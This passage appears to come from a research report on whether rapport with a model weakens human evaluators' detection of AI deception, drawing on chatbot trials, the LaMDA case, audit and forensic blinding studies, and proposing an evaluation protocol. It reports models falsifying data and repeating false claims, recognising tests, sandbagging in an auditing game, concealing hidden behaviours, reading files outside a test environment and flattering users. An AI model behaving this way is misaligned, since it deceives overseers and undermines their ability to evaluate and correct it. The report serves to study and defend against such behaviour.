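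The results below compare the two warm versions with the two cold ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

| What people rated | Warm versions compared with cold | Change over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | 7.4 points higher | Lead fell from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | No detectable difference | No detectable change in the difference |
| Feeling connected and understood | 10.3 points higher | Fell for all versions, and faster for warm ones |
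| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 points higher | Rose for all versions, and faster for warm ones |
| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | 14.5 points higher | Stable after the first week |
| Believing that AI is really conscious | 4.9 points higher | Measured only at the end |

The third row is the closest to rapport. The feeling of connection fell by about 1.7 points a week, which suggests that rapport doesn't keep building as people talk with a model. Attachment grew, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose access to the chatbot. At the end, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to it. The odds were about twice as high as in a separate group of 1,506 people who had talked with the AI only once, although the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to the two groups.

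If rapport weakens an evaluator's judgement, the early sessions might be the riskiest, but if attachment does, the risk would grow with time. Kirk and colleagues didn't measure judgements of honesty, so their data can't show which is true.

People liked the warm versions more but didn't rate them as more helpful. This is mildly reassuring, because it means that liking a model didn't make every judgement of it more favourable. However, nobody checked the helpfulness ratings against the quality of the answers, and a helpful model can still be dishonest.

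The moderately warm version was the most engaging and created the strongest attachment, while the warmest put people off somewhat. Among 100 models the researchers scored, released between 2023 and 2025, newer models tended to be warmer, and the typical 2025 model fell between the neutral and moderately warm versions. An evaluator is therefore more likely to encounter a model that is appealingly warm than one that is too warm.

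Giving the chatbot a memory had little effect on liking or attachment. Even among people whose chatbot had no memory, those with a warm version gave it ratings 13 points higher for how much it remembered about them. Starting each session with a blank conversation may therefore do little to keep an evaluator from growing attached.

Warmth also changed what the model said. In tests across a slightly wider range of warmth settings than the trial used, its sycophancy score rose from 37% at the coldest to 89% at the warmest. People in the trial may therefore have responded partly to agreement and flattery.

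The shift in beliefs about consciousness is the trial's best evidence that repeated contact can change a judgement about AI. A single conversation had no detectable effect on those beliefs (0.9 points). However, the people who had only one conversation answered about a month later, while the others answered just after their last session. That delay could explain some of the difference between one conversation and twenty.

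Over the month-long trial, each participant had twenty conversations of 5 to 10 minutes, or 100 to 200 minutes in total. The tester in the earlier example spent more time than that with her coding model in a day. Evaluators who work with a model full-time could react more strongly, or they could tire of it sooner.

In another four-week trial, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot by text, in a neutral voice or in an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They exchanged more than 300,000 messages, an average of more than 300 per person. None of the conditions significantly changed loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use of it.

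These results seem to conflict with Kirk and colleagues' finding that personal conversations increased people's reliance on the AI by 8.6 points. But the trials measured different things, and Kirk's had about twice as many people, so it could detect smaller effects. Fang and colleagues did find that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes regardless of their assigned condition, and that those who trusted it more were more dependent on it. Neither pattern shows cause and effect, since people already inclined to depend on a chatbot might use and trust it more.

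People may also fail to recognise their own attachment. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), 45 participants scored higher on a measure of attachment to AI at the end of the study than before it. When asked directly, 21 of them denied having become emotionally attached, citing the AI's unnatural style and limited emotional intelligence. A developer that asks its testers whether they have grown fond of a model could get similar denials.

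### The Google engineer who tested LaMDA

Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's Responsible AI organisation, is the best-known case of a tester whose view of a model changed. In autumn 2021, he signed up to test whether LaMDA, the company's chatbot system, used discriminatory or hateful language. According to Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'* (2022), he asked it about religion to look for bias, then had further conversations with it "for my own personal edification". He said it told him one day that it had a soul.

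By April 2022, Blake Lemoine was sending Google executives a document arguing that LaMDA was sentient. *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (Tiku, 2022) reports that he reached this conclusion as a priest, not as a scientist, and then tried to prove it by experiment. He told Tiku, "I know a person when I talk to it." *Google fires software engineer Blake Lemoine* (Cabral, 2022) quotes him as saying that LaMDA had been "incredibly consistent" for six months about what it wanted and what rights it had. In *How Blake Lemoine Stuck Up for His Friend, the Machine* (Guterl, 2022), he describes himself and LaMDA as friends.

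Google said that ethicists and technologists had reviewed Lemoine's concerns and found no evidence that LaMDA was sentient and plenty that it wasn't. It also said that hundreds of researchers and engineers had talked with LaMDA and that nobody else had made such a claim. The company put Lemoine on leave for breaking its confidentiality policy and dismissed him that July. Engadget's *Google fires researcher who claimed LaMDA AI was sentient* quotes a statement in which Google called his claims "wholly unfounded" and said that LaMDA had been through 11 reviews.

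The consistency that impressed Lemoine is weaker evidence than it seems. When Tiku asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it said no. Lemoine said this was because she had treated it like a robot, so it told her what she wanted to hear. If he was right, LaMDA's answers depended on how people approached it, and they may have stayed consistent for six months because he kept asking similar questions. He began his own interview with LaMDA by assuming that it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient.

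An evaluator who settles into one way of talking with a model could make the same mistake and assume she knows how it behaves in general because she is familiar with how it answers her.

Lemoine noticed that LaMDA made false statements. *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (Lemoine, 2022) is an interview pieced together from nine conversations on two days. In it, he remarks that LaMDA often describes things it can't have done, such as being in a classroom, and it replies that it is trying to empathise. He asks what it means by such statements, and then how anyone could tell that its feelings are real. When it suggests looking for variables in its code that track emotions, he objects that this isn't so easy. Soon afterwards, he promises LaMDA that he cares about it and will do everything he can to make others treat it well.

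So he had kept some of his scepticism, but he treated the false statements as clumsy attempts at sympathy rather than a reason to doubt LaMDA's claims about itself. Participants in the messaging study explained away their AI partner's slips in much the same way.

The published accounts don't show that LaMDA misled Lemoine on purpose or in pursuit of a goal, so this isn't a case of undetected deception. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, argued that such systems never develop intent. No agreed test for sentience exists that could establish who was right, as Lemoine's collaborator acknowledged during the interview. The accounts also don't suggest that Lemoine missed any hateful or discriminatory language, which he had signed up to look for.

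Lemoine's judgement changed over months of contact, but the contact may not have been the main cause. Tiku suggests that his religious background may have predisposed him to believe in LaMDA. Hundreds of Google employees talked with LaMDA and were unconvinced, which also suggests that contact wasn't the main cause, although Google didn't say how long they had talked with it. Kirk and colleagues' trial found that warm models shifted beliefs about AI consciousness by about 5 points out of 100, a much smaller change than Lemoine's.

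Two of Lemoine's colleagues disagreed with him. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, looked into Lemoine's claims and rejected them, although he had felt some of the same pull. He had written about his own conversations with LaMDA that "I felt the ground shift under my feet". Mitchell, who hadn't taken part in the conversations, read a shortened version of the interview and saw only a computer program. But she had warned about this kind of illusion before, so her reaction can't show that readers judge better than participants.

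### Cases since 2025

No known case from 2025 or 2026 shows a professional evaluator missing a model's deception because of rapport. That is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, since an evaluator who never discovered the deception would have nothing to report.

OpenClaw agents are programs that carry out tasks on a user's computer. Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta, tried one on a test inbox for weeks before using it on her real email. According to *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026), the agent lost her instruction to ask before acting and deleted the whole inbox while she ran to her computer to stop it. In posts quoted in Futurism's *Safety Last*, she called this a rookie mistake and said she had come to trust the agent because it worked well with unimportant email.

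The agent's failure looks like an error rather than deception, and Yue wasn't carrying out a formal evaluation. Her trust also seems to have come from the agent's record rather than any feeling of connection. She let it handle her real email after it had worked well for weeks in a test inbox, but that wasn't good evidence of how it would behave in her real one. The problem would be worse with a deceptive model, which could behave well until the test was over if it recognised that it was being tested.

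In a second case, OECD's *ChatGPT Reinforces Delusions, Leading to Mental Health Crisis in Canadian Man* (2025) reports that Allan Brooks, a Toronto man who wasn't an evaluator, spent 300 hours talking with ChatGPT over 21 days, or more than 14 hours a day. ChatGPT repeatedly supported his false belief that he had made a mathematical breakthrough. Fortune (2025) reports that he broke free of the belief with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini. Gemini had taken no part in the weeks of conversation that sustained the belief, but one case can't show that a second opinion usually works.

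Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later studied the full set of chats. He hadn't taken part in them, and he already knew from press coverage that the breakthrough wasn't real. Wilkins reports in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT* that Adler still began to doubt his own expertise as he read.

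## What rotation and blinding do in other kinds of inspection

Two precautions might keep an evaluator's relationship with a model from influencing the verdict. Rotation replaces the evaluator after a set number of sessions or a set time. Blinding withholds information that could sway a judge, such as the model's identity or an earlier verdict. There is little evidence on either from AI evaluation, so the best evidence comes from studies of factory inspectors, auditors, clinicians and fingerprint examiners. These studies apply to AI testing only by analogy, and none measured rapport.

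### Factory auditors who return to the same site

Many large companies pay auditors to check their suppliers' factories for violations such as child labour, illegal wages and blocked fire exits. The auditors sometimes miss a great deal. In 2012, auditors certified working conditions at a factory in Pakistan weeks before a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped behind locked emergency exits.

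Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 audits that one auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. They compared audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories couldn't explain the results. They also allowed for the tendency of later audits to find fewer violations, as one would expect if factories fix some of their problems. The company assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, so it probably wasn't sending familiar auditors to the factories that were improving.

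| Feature of the audit | Violations reported |
|---|---|
| A team member had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The factory or its agent paid for the audit, instead of the buyer | 8% fewer |
| The team's best-trained member had taken one more course | 2% more |
| The team was all female, instead of all male | 6% more |
| The team was mixed, instead of all male | 7% more |

The average audit found 6.5 violations, so a returning auditor lowered the count to about 6.2. Short and colleagues suggest that returning auditors may concentrate on the problems they noted last time and overlook new ones, come to sympathise with the managers, or even take bribes. The researchers couldn't tell which of these explained the lower count.

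They also had no independent count of the violations in each factory. Returning auditors may have missed real violations, or they may have known the site well enough to ignore trivial ones that a newcomer would report. In lie-detection terms, their catch rate, their false-alarm rate, or both may have fallen.

Teams reported fewer violations when an auditor had inspected the factory before, but more when their auditors had longer general experience, although each additional year made less difference. Teams with more training also reported more violations. If these relationships are causal, two extra courses would roughly offset the effect of having a returning auditor.

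### Financial audits after a change of partner

In the United States, the partner who leads a public company's audit must hand it over to someone else after at most five years, so that a newcomer can take a fresh look at the accounts.

Gipper, Hail and Leuz, in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, studied mandatory partner rotation using data from the US audit regulator for 2008 to 2014. The sample covered 3,300 clients of the six largest audit firms and 2,385 mandatory changes of partner, according to CPA Practice Advisor. On average, audit quality didn't detectably decline during a partner's term, and there was little sign that a new partner's fresh look improved it. Audits took more hours after a handover, probably because the new partner had to learn about the client, then fewer over the partner's term.

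*Mandatory Audit Partner Rotations and Audit Quality in the United States* identified rotations from company filings and also found no material improvement. Its only statistically significant result was that accounts were more likely to contain a material misstatement after a rotation, particularly when the audit firm had not worked for the client for long. The study calls this evidence "somewhat limited", but it is what one would expect if rotation loses useful knowledge. When the firm is also fairly new to the client, the incoming partner has fewer colleagues who understand the client's business.

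Audit firms try to prevent that loss. Gipper told CFO Dive that incoming partners shadow outgoing ones before the change, and that firms put more effort into risky and complex clients. Shadowing may help explain why rotation did so little harm or good. The incoming partner learns about the client from her predecessor, but she may also adopt the predecessor's opinion of it.

These results don't show that attachment to a client is harmless. A new partner works for the same firm, which still wants to keep the client. If lenient audits come mostly from that financial interest, changing the partner won't make them stricter.

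Replacing the whole audit firm would also break the financial tie, but it would lose more knowledge. In an earlier version of their paper, *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (2017), Gipper and colleagues found that changes of firm and early changes of partner were more disruptive than mandatory changes of partner, and more likely to affect audit quality.

Unforced changes are hard to interpret, however, because they often follow trouble. In *Determinants and Career Consequences of Early Audit Partner Rotations*, the same researchers examined 3,973 changes of partner. Early changes tended to go with serious problems, such as accounts the company had to correct, except when the partner left for an ordinary reason such as retirement. Similarly, if a developer replaced its testers only after they had missed something, its records might make rotation look harmful.

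### Assigning, paying and checking auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with high pollution potential must have an environmental audit every year. Plants used to choose and pay their own auditors. The rules barred an audit firm from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, but this didn't make the audits honest, and plants could still shop around for a lenient auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the readings they reported.

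Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system at 473 plants over two years. At a randomly chosen half of the plants, they made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
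- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the engineers' earned more.

The engineers also repeated some readings at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors there had wrongly reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The reforms cut such false reports by about 80%. The figures for airborne particles show how auditors had invented results that met the legal limit without looking suspiciously good.

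| Share of particle readings just below the limit (75–100% of it) | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Reported by auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Measured by independent engineers | 19% | 14% |

Plants under the reformed system also went on to pollute less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at plants under the reformed system. The reforms therefore changed what the same firms were willing to report, so better auditors can't explain the improvement.

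The results can't be credited to random assignment alone, because every reformed plant received the whole package. The sample was too small to test each part separately, and Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. If nobody checks the readings, a plant can bribe whichever auditor it gets. If the plant still chooses its auditor, checks give the auditor only a weak reason to be honest, because a reputation for leniency still brings in work. And an assigned auditor can't take proper measurements if the fee doesn't cover the cost of taking them.

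Checking and performance pay each seem to have had a separate effect. Reported pollution at the reformed plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the pay for accuracy began. Auditors working under the old system also reported more accurately when engineers had recently rechecked one of their plants. Neither comparison was randomised, so both are weaker evidence than the main result.

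The auditors in Gujarat mostly had a financial reason to misreport, and many probably knew that their figures were false. A tester who has come to like a model may sincerely believe its claims. Paying her for accuracy wouldn't help much if she can't tell that she is wrong, but repeating a random sample of her checks would expose her errors whatever their cause.

### Medical assessors who don't know the treatment

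In a clinical trial, an assessor who knows which patients received the new treatment may see the improvement she hopes for. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues looked for trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same outcome, and found 21 with usable data, covering 4,391 patients (*Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, 2012). Most of the outcomes required some judgement, such as whether a wound had healed.

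The unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit of the new treatments by 36% on average, as measured by the odds ratio, which compares the odds of failure under two treatments. Suppose 100 patients receive a new treatment and 100 receive an old one, and blinded assessors count 40 failures with the new treatment and 50 with the old. With a 36% exaggeration, unblinded assessors would count only 30 failures with the new treatment and still count 50 with the old.

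In the real trials, unblinded assessors were too optimistic about both groups, recording 35% fewer failures than blinded assessors among patients who had the new treatment and 18% fewer among the others. The two kinds of assessor agreed on 78% of patients in the median trial, and changing the verdict on 3% of patients would typically have removed the bias. So two evaluators could agree on most of a model's answers even if one of them is biased enough to change the overall result.

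Hróbjartsson and colleagues attribute the bias to what assessors hope or expect to see. They had no direct measure of either, so they rated how involved each unblinded assessor was in the trial, and found no significant link with the size of the bias. With only 21 trials, they could easily have missed one. The bias also varied greatly from trial to trial and sometimes went in the opposite direction, so they advise against using 36% as a standard correction.

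In *Empirical Evidence of Observer Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, Salazar, Moustgaard and colleagues later extended the analysis to 66 trials with 9,451 patients and estimated a somewhat lower average exaggeration of 29%.

*Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) found no such effect across 142 meta-analyses covering 1,153 trials. In the 46 meta-analyses that tested the blinding of assessors on subjective outcomes, trials with and without blinded assessors gave almost identical results on average. The ratio of their odds ratios was 1.01, where 1 means no difference, with a plausible range from 0.86 to 1.18.

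But Moustgaard and colleagues had to compare different trials, which may have differed in much more than blinding, while Hróbjartsson's team compared two assessments of the same patients. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a review of both kinds of evidence, rates confidence in the comparisons within trials as moderate and in those between trials as low. The comparisons within trials are better evidence that knowing the treatment can bias an assessor. Those between trials suggest that the average benefit of blinding across medicine may be small, although Moustgaard and colleagues still recommend it.

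Researchers in a medical trial can hide the treatment from the assessor because someone else gives it, but nobody can hide rapport from a tester when it forms in the tester's own conversation with the model. A developer could instead have a second judge read the log without knowing which model wrote it or what the first tester concluded.

The second judge might still recognise the model by its style. Trials of psychological treatments have a similar problem, because a patient can reveal their treatment to an assessor by mentioning a therapist. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* reviewed 52 such trials. All 18 that used assessors' ratings as their main measure reported blinding the assessors, but five didn't explain how they had kept them blind.

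### Case details in forensic laboratories

Forensic examiners often know details of a case that are irrelevant to the sample they are examining. The psychologist Itiel Dror and his colleagues tested whether such details change experts' verdicts. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment in which fingerprint examiners unknowingly re-examined pairs of prints they had judged before. This time they heard either that the suspect had confessed or that he had a verified alibi, and they changed 17% of their earlier judgements. In another study, DNA analysts who knew that one suspect had accepted a plea bargain reached different opinions about the same DNA mixture than analysts who didn't know.

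The story can't explain every changed verdict. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* reports that examiners sometimes change their minds about the same prints even when they have been told nothing that might bias them. To measure the effect of context, researchers have to subtract the rate of that ordinary inconsistency from the 17%.

Some forensic laboratories now withhold case details that an examiner doesn't need. Critics object that context can make verdicts more accurate, since a suspect who has confessed probably left the print. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, by Bill Thompson, examines this objection with signal detection theory. The examiner declares a match when two prints look similar enough to pass a threshold, and incriminating details may lower that threshold.

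A small shift in an examiner's threshold can make a match much weaker evidence. Suppose an examiner correctly matches 70% of pairs of prints from the same finger and wrongly matches 1 in 1,000 pairs from different fingers. If case details, such as a confession, lower her threshold by half a standard deviation, she will match about 85% of the same-finger pairs but also about 5 in 1,000 of the different-finger pairs. A match was 700 times as likely for a same-finger pair as for a different-finger pair, and is now only about 175 times as likely. A court that doesn't know about the shift will give the match too much weight. It may also count the confession twice, once directly and once through the examiner's verdict.

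According to *Science, evidence, law, and justice*, Thompson concluded that lower thresholds of this kind can markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person. In a safety evaluation, the same double counting could occur if a second tester heard the first one's opinion before judging the model. The developer would then have two verdicts that provide less evidence than two independent ones.

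Sequential unmasking is a compromise between giving examiners all the context and giving them none. An examiner first studies the crime-scene print by itself and records its features. She sees the suspect's print only after that, and she records her comparison before learning any other details she needs. If she later revises her judgement, she keeps the original on file and notes what changed her mind. A reviewer can then separate what she saw in the prints from what she took from the context.

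The experiments on context show why recording a judgement early might help, but they didn't test the procedure. It can work only if the judgement comes before the biasing information. A tester who records her verdict before reading her colleagues' opinions protects it from their influence, but not from any rapport she has built during four friendly hours with the model.

### Losing attachment and familiarity together

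AI evaluators face some of these pressures too. The clearest is expectation, because an evaluator may know which company made the model, how it did in earlier tests and what result her team hopes for. Habit is another, because an evaluator who tests the same model again may keep asking the questions that exposed problems last time.

A developer, unlike a model, can choose and pay its tester. An outside testing company that depends on a developer for business has much the same conflict of interest as an auditor paid by the factory it audits. Rotating individual testers wouldn't remove that conflict, just as changing the audit partner doesn't remove the audit firm's financial interest.

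Liking is the pressure most relevant to rapport, but the evidence for it here is the weakest. Returning factory auditors report fewer violations, and liking is only one of several possible reasons. None of these studies isolated the effect of fatigue either. Rotation also gives tired testers a rest, so if fresh testers caught more lies, that wouldn't prove that the previous ones had grown attached to the model.

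Rotation removes inspectors' knowledge as well as any attachment they have formed. In factories it seems to do slightly more good than harm, while in financial audits it brought no clear gain and perhaps some harm. This may be because the factory auditors filled in a standard checklist, which a trained newcomer can use on her first day, whereas a company's accounts can take months to understand. Testing a model involves both kinds of work. A newcomer can compare a report with a log straight away, but she may not know that the model tends to describe skipped checks as "not applicable".

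A departing tester could hand over much of that knowledge in writing. Her successor could study her confirmed cases of true and false answers, much as the classifier in the RogueAI experiment learned from labelled games. Studying written cases also seems less likely than shadowing to pass on her fondness for the model, although no study has compared the two.

How often to rotate testers depends on which feeling makes them worse at detecting deception. Replacing them often should help if the cause is attachment, which grew during Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial. But it could make detection worse if the cause is the early sense of connection, which faded, because every tester would judge the model while that feeling was strongest.

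## How a human evaluation of a persuasive model can be designed

Developers already take some precautions that would limit rapport's influence, such as hiding which model wrote an answer and bringing in outside testers. A stronger design would have someone other than the person who talked with the model give the verdict, and base it on facts the model can't influence. Most of the evidence for the individual steps comes from settings without AI, and no known study has tested them together.

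### How developers and outside testers work now

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports more than 5,000 hours of work by over 400 external testers. That averages about 12 hours each, several times longer than participants spent with the chatbot in Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial. But we can't tell from the average whether testers worked in short or long sessions, or whether a few people did most of the work.

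One of these campaigns used blinding. OpenAI asked 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence, law enforcement or security to test whether GPT-5's reasoning version would help someone plan a violent attack. Each tester talked with it and the older o3 in parallel, without knowing which was which, and compared their answers. They rated the newer model safer 65% of the time.

The models were anonymous, so their reputations couldn't sway the testers. But the testers who held the conversations also gave the ratings, so rapport could still affect them.

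Academic sessions can be much shorter. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people each spent about 45 minutes trying to make a model behave harmfully. They made 82 attempts, which averaged 6.7 exchanges, with a maximum of 26. They also found the work tiring, and effort was their highest workload rating. A short session leaves less time for attachment to grow, but fatigue could still affect a verdict given at the end.

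Manual red-teaming studies differ in who does the testing. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) sorts these studies by the testers' role, expertise and number, and by whether they worked alone or in teams. To study rapport, researchers would also need to record how long each tester spent with the model.

Many tests for deception now use set tasks instead of open conversation. For one test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), researchers gave the model a question that would normally need a web search, made the search tool unavailable, and counted how often its final answer didn't disclose this. They already knew the tool was unavailable, so they didn't have to judge whether the model sounded honest.

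Outside testers often have little time with a model. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra. In a simulated research task, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When the testers asked follow-up questions, it sometimes repeated the false claims or withheld a correction. In 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at a higher one, its reasoning mentioned that it was being tested. Apollo therefore concluded that the low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

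At 17 falsifications in 10,000 runs, a person who ran the same task by hand 50 times would have about an 8% chance of seeing even one, and would need about 1,760 runs for a 95% chance. Even a detached tester is unlikely to find deception this rare by chatting, so she is more useful judging cases that automated tests have picked out.

For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, experts read hundreds of transcripts by hand, while automated tests generated tens of thousands and AI models helped review them. An expert who only reads transcripts has no relationship with the model to protect. But outside evaluators, not Anthropic's internal tests, caught the recent incidents described in the *System Card*, including one in which the model read files outside its test environment. Anthropic also acknowledges that its automated audit has limited coverage of very long tasks,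 which would give a human tester the most time to form an attachment.

### A blind auditing game

In an auditing game, one team gives a model a hidden flaw, and a second team tries to find it without knowing what the first team did. Marks and colleagues ran an early auditing game in 2025. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues adapted the idea to sandbagging, in which a model conceals how capable it is.

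The first team, the red team, prepared five models. Two performed badly on some tests unless the input contained a secret password. The other three did not do this, but the red team gave them features that might look suspicious. One overused double negatives, one sometimes switched languages while reasoning, and one was a small model padded to look larger.

The second team, the blue team, had three or four members. They didn't know which models were sandbagging or how the red team had trained them, and they had to disclose any information they received by accident. In the first phase they had 160 person-hours, or about 32 for each model. They could read transcripts, question the models and examine their internal activity, but they couldn't retrain them.

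The evaluators classified one of the five models correctly. They caught one of the two sandbaggers, missed the other, and wrongly suspected all three innocent models. They wrote in their report that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", the sandbagger they had missed. Cedar was hard to catch because the red team had trained it to imitate a weaker model's answers, so its mistakes looked like that model's ordinary mistakes.

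In a second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could retrain the models. Training Cedar on a single correct answer made its scores jump, which exposed it. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because it ran out of time.

Taylor and colleagues tested for hidden ability rather than false statements in conversation, and they didn't measure rapport. Their result is direct evidence that blinded people can fail badly when they rely mainly on transcripts and questions, even with plenty of time. Keeping evaluators detached would not have made Cedar's answers more revealing. But the final game had only one blue team and five models, too few to establish how often such teams fail.

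Including models that were not sandbagging was valuable because the blue team suspected four of the five models. If all five had been sandbagging, that suspicion would have looked like skill.

Varied questions may help more than a long conversation. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. When the investigator used only ordinary chat, one of the ten guesses was right in 35.5% of runs.

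Prompting techniques such as writing the first words of the model's answer for it did not improve on this by themselves. But when a second AI model supplied varied prompts for the same techniques, success rose to between 52% and 58%. Most of the gain came from models that were easier to audit, and it largely disappeared for the hardest ones. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, which is well behind current models, and no people took part, so the benefit for human testers is an inference.

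### A protocol for keeping rapport out of the verdict

The protocol below combines six steps. The third column shows whether the evidence comes from people judging AI models or from another setting.

| Step | Closest evidence | Direct or inferred | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person questions the model and another judges the transcript | People in a conversation believed the speaker more than observers did | Inferred from people judging people | A second person's time |
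| Questions are fixed in advance and repeated in fresh sessions | Varied prompts helped an AI investigator find hidden behaviours | Inferred from AI judging AI | Unplanned follow-up questions are lost |
| Judges check claims against outside facts | Background information raised accuracy from 57% to 75% | Inferred from people judging people | Reliable logs and time to read them |
| Known honest and deceptive sessions are mixed in | Innocent models revealed a blue team's false alarms | Direct for measuring errors, but not for rapport | Preparing realistic examples |
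| Judges record verdicts before they confer | Case details changed some fingerprint examiners' verdicts | Inferred from forensic work | A short delay |
| Evaluators rotate and leave written notes | Returning factory auditors reported 4% fewer violations | Inferred from inspections | Lost knowledge and time spent on handovers |

Under this protocol, the tester could still spend a friendly day with the coding model, but at the end she would submit questions instead of a verdict. If the model's account of its checks seemed to lack detail, she might write, "How many checks finished, and how long did each one take?" A colleague or a program would then give the model the same job in 20 new sessions and ask that question in each one.

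This design keeps the benefits of open conversation. Levine's expert interviewers did well when they could choose their own questions, and a tester who follows her curiosity may find a problem nobody planned for. Her rapport with the model could still lead her to drop a promising line of questioning, but it could no longer lead her to judge an answer too leniently, because she doesn't judge the answers.

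A fresh session clears the model's record of what the tester has said, so the model can't tailor its answers to doubts she expressed earlier. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) uses a similar arrangement with an AI judge, which reads a model's answers to several questions, each from a new conversation, and looks for unusual behaviour that recurs across them.

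One weakness of the method, noted in that judge's instructions, is that many hidden behaviours appear only in particular kinds of task. Questions about a model's coding should therefore follow a real coding job. The instructions also tell the judge to name the most likely hidden behaviour "even if the evidence is weak", which encourages accusations. This may suit a search for leads, but a team that wants a verdict should decide how much evidence a flag requires and give every judge the same rule.

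#### What the judge reads

The judge should receive the transcript without the model's name or the questioner's opinion of the model. A judge who only reads the transcript can't build rapport by talking with the model, but the transcript still shows the model's warm manner. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment with factual questions, a warm chatbot made people more willing to accept wrong answers, although many of them never sent it a message.

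A program could delete greetings, praise and emojis before the judge sees the text. That might also delete evidence, because a model could use praise to steer the questioner away from a subject. To address this, the judge could record a verdict on the edited version, then read the original and note any change in the verdict. Nobody has tested this method, and it roughly doubles the reading.

Judges should rate their suspicion from 0 to 10 as well as choosing "lie", "honest" or "unsure", and should quote the passage that influenced them most. Graded ratings let researchers separate sensitivity from response bias more reliably, and the quotation lets others check the basis for each judgment. Similarly, Taylor and colleagues' blue team could win only if a referee found its evidence clear enough.

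#### Checking a sample of the claims

A team rarely has time to check everything in a model's reports, but it can check a random sample, as the engineers in Gujarat did with pollution readings. If five of a model's 40 checkable claims are false, checking eight at random gives a 69% chance of finding at least one false one.

The claims to check should be selected at random, because a tester who chooses for herself may skip the ones she already believes, and rapport would affect those most. The logs must also come from a system the model can't edit. Some claims, such as a model's account of why it chose one method over another, have no outside record. A judge should mark these as unverified even if they sound convincing.

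#### Sessions with known answers

Sessions in which the developer knows whether the model lied can be used to estimate judges' catch and false-alarm rates, though only roughly. If judges catch 50% of 20 planted lies, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points. With 100 lies, it is still about 10 points. A developer can therefore learn more about its judges as a group than about any one of them.

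The planted lies must resemble the lies that judges would need to detect outside the test. AuditBench's public models could supply the lies, but their style may differ enough from the tested model's for judges to recognise them. A developer could instead instruct its own model to conceal a failure. The style would then match, but a model may lie differently when instructed to than when pursuing a goal of its own.

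The mix of lies and truths matters too, as OpenAI's test of an automated monitor shows. The monitor read GPT-5's private reasoning to detect deception. When tested on conversations that OpenAI already knew to be honest or deceptive, it caught 84% of the deceptive ones, and 81% of the conversations it flagged were deceptive. If half of the test conversations were deceptive, it must have flagged about 20% of the honest ones. Yet it flagged only 2.1% of GPT-5's responses in conversations typical of ordinary use. Either the test conversations were mostly honest or the monitor behaved differently on them. Reporting the false-alarm rate, the share of honest conversations flagged as deceptive, would show which, and human evaluations should report it too.

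Planting many lies could also make judges more suspicious than they would be in ordinary work. The developer can limit this by varying the share of lies from batch to batch and telling judges that it varies.

#### Who should rotate

If one person explores the model and others judge the transcripts, the explorer has the most opportunity to grow attached because she spends the most time talking with the model. A developer could assign a new explorer for each version of the model. It could keep the judges for as long as the group's results on known sessions hold steady, since the familiarity with the model's habits that they gain from reading many sessions may be useful.

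This division is a guess, and no study supports a particular interval. In her notes, the departing explorer should put each false answer next to the log entry that showed it was false, and leave out her general impression of the model.

### Combining several judges' verdicts

A team with three judges has to decide how many must flag an answer before it acts. Suppose each judge catches 35% of lies and wrongly flags 26% of truths, like the invented evaluator after her friendly sessions, and that their errors are independent. The chance that at least two of them flag a lie is

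3 × 0.35² × 0.65 + 0.35³ = 0.28

and the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.65³ = 0.73

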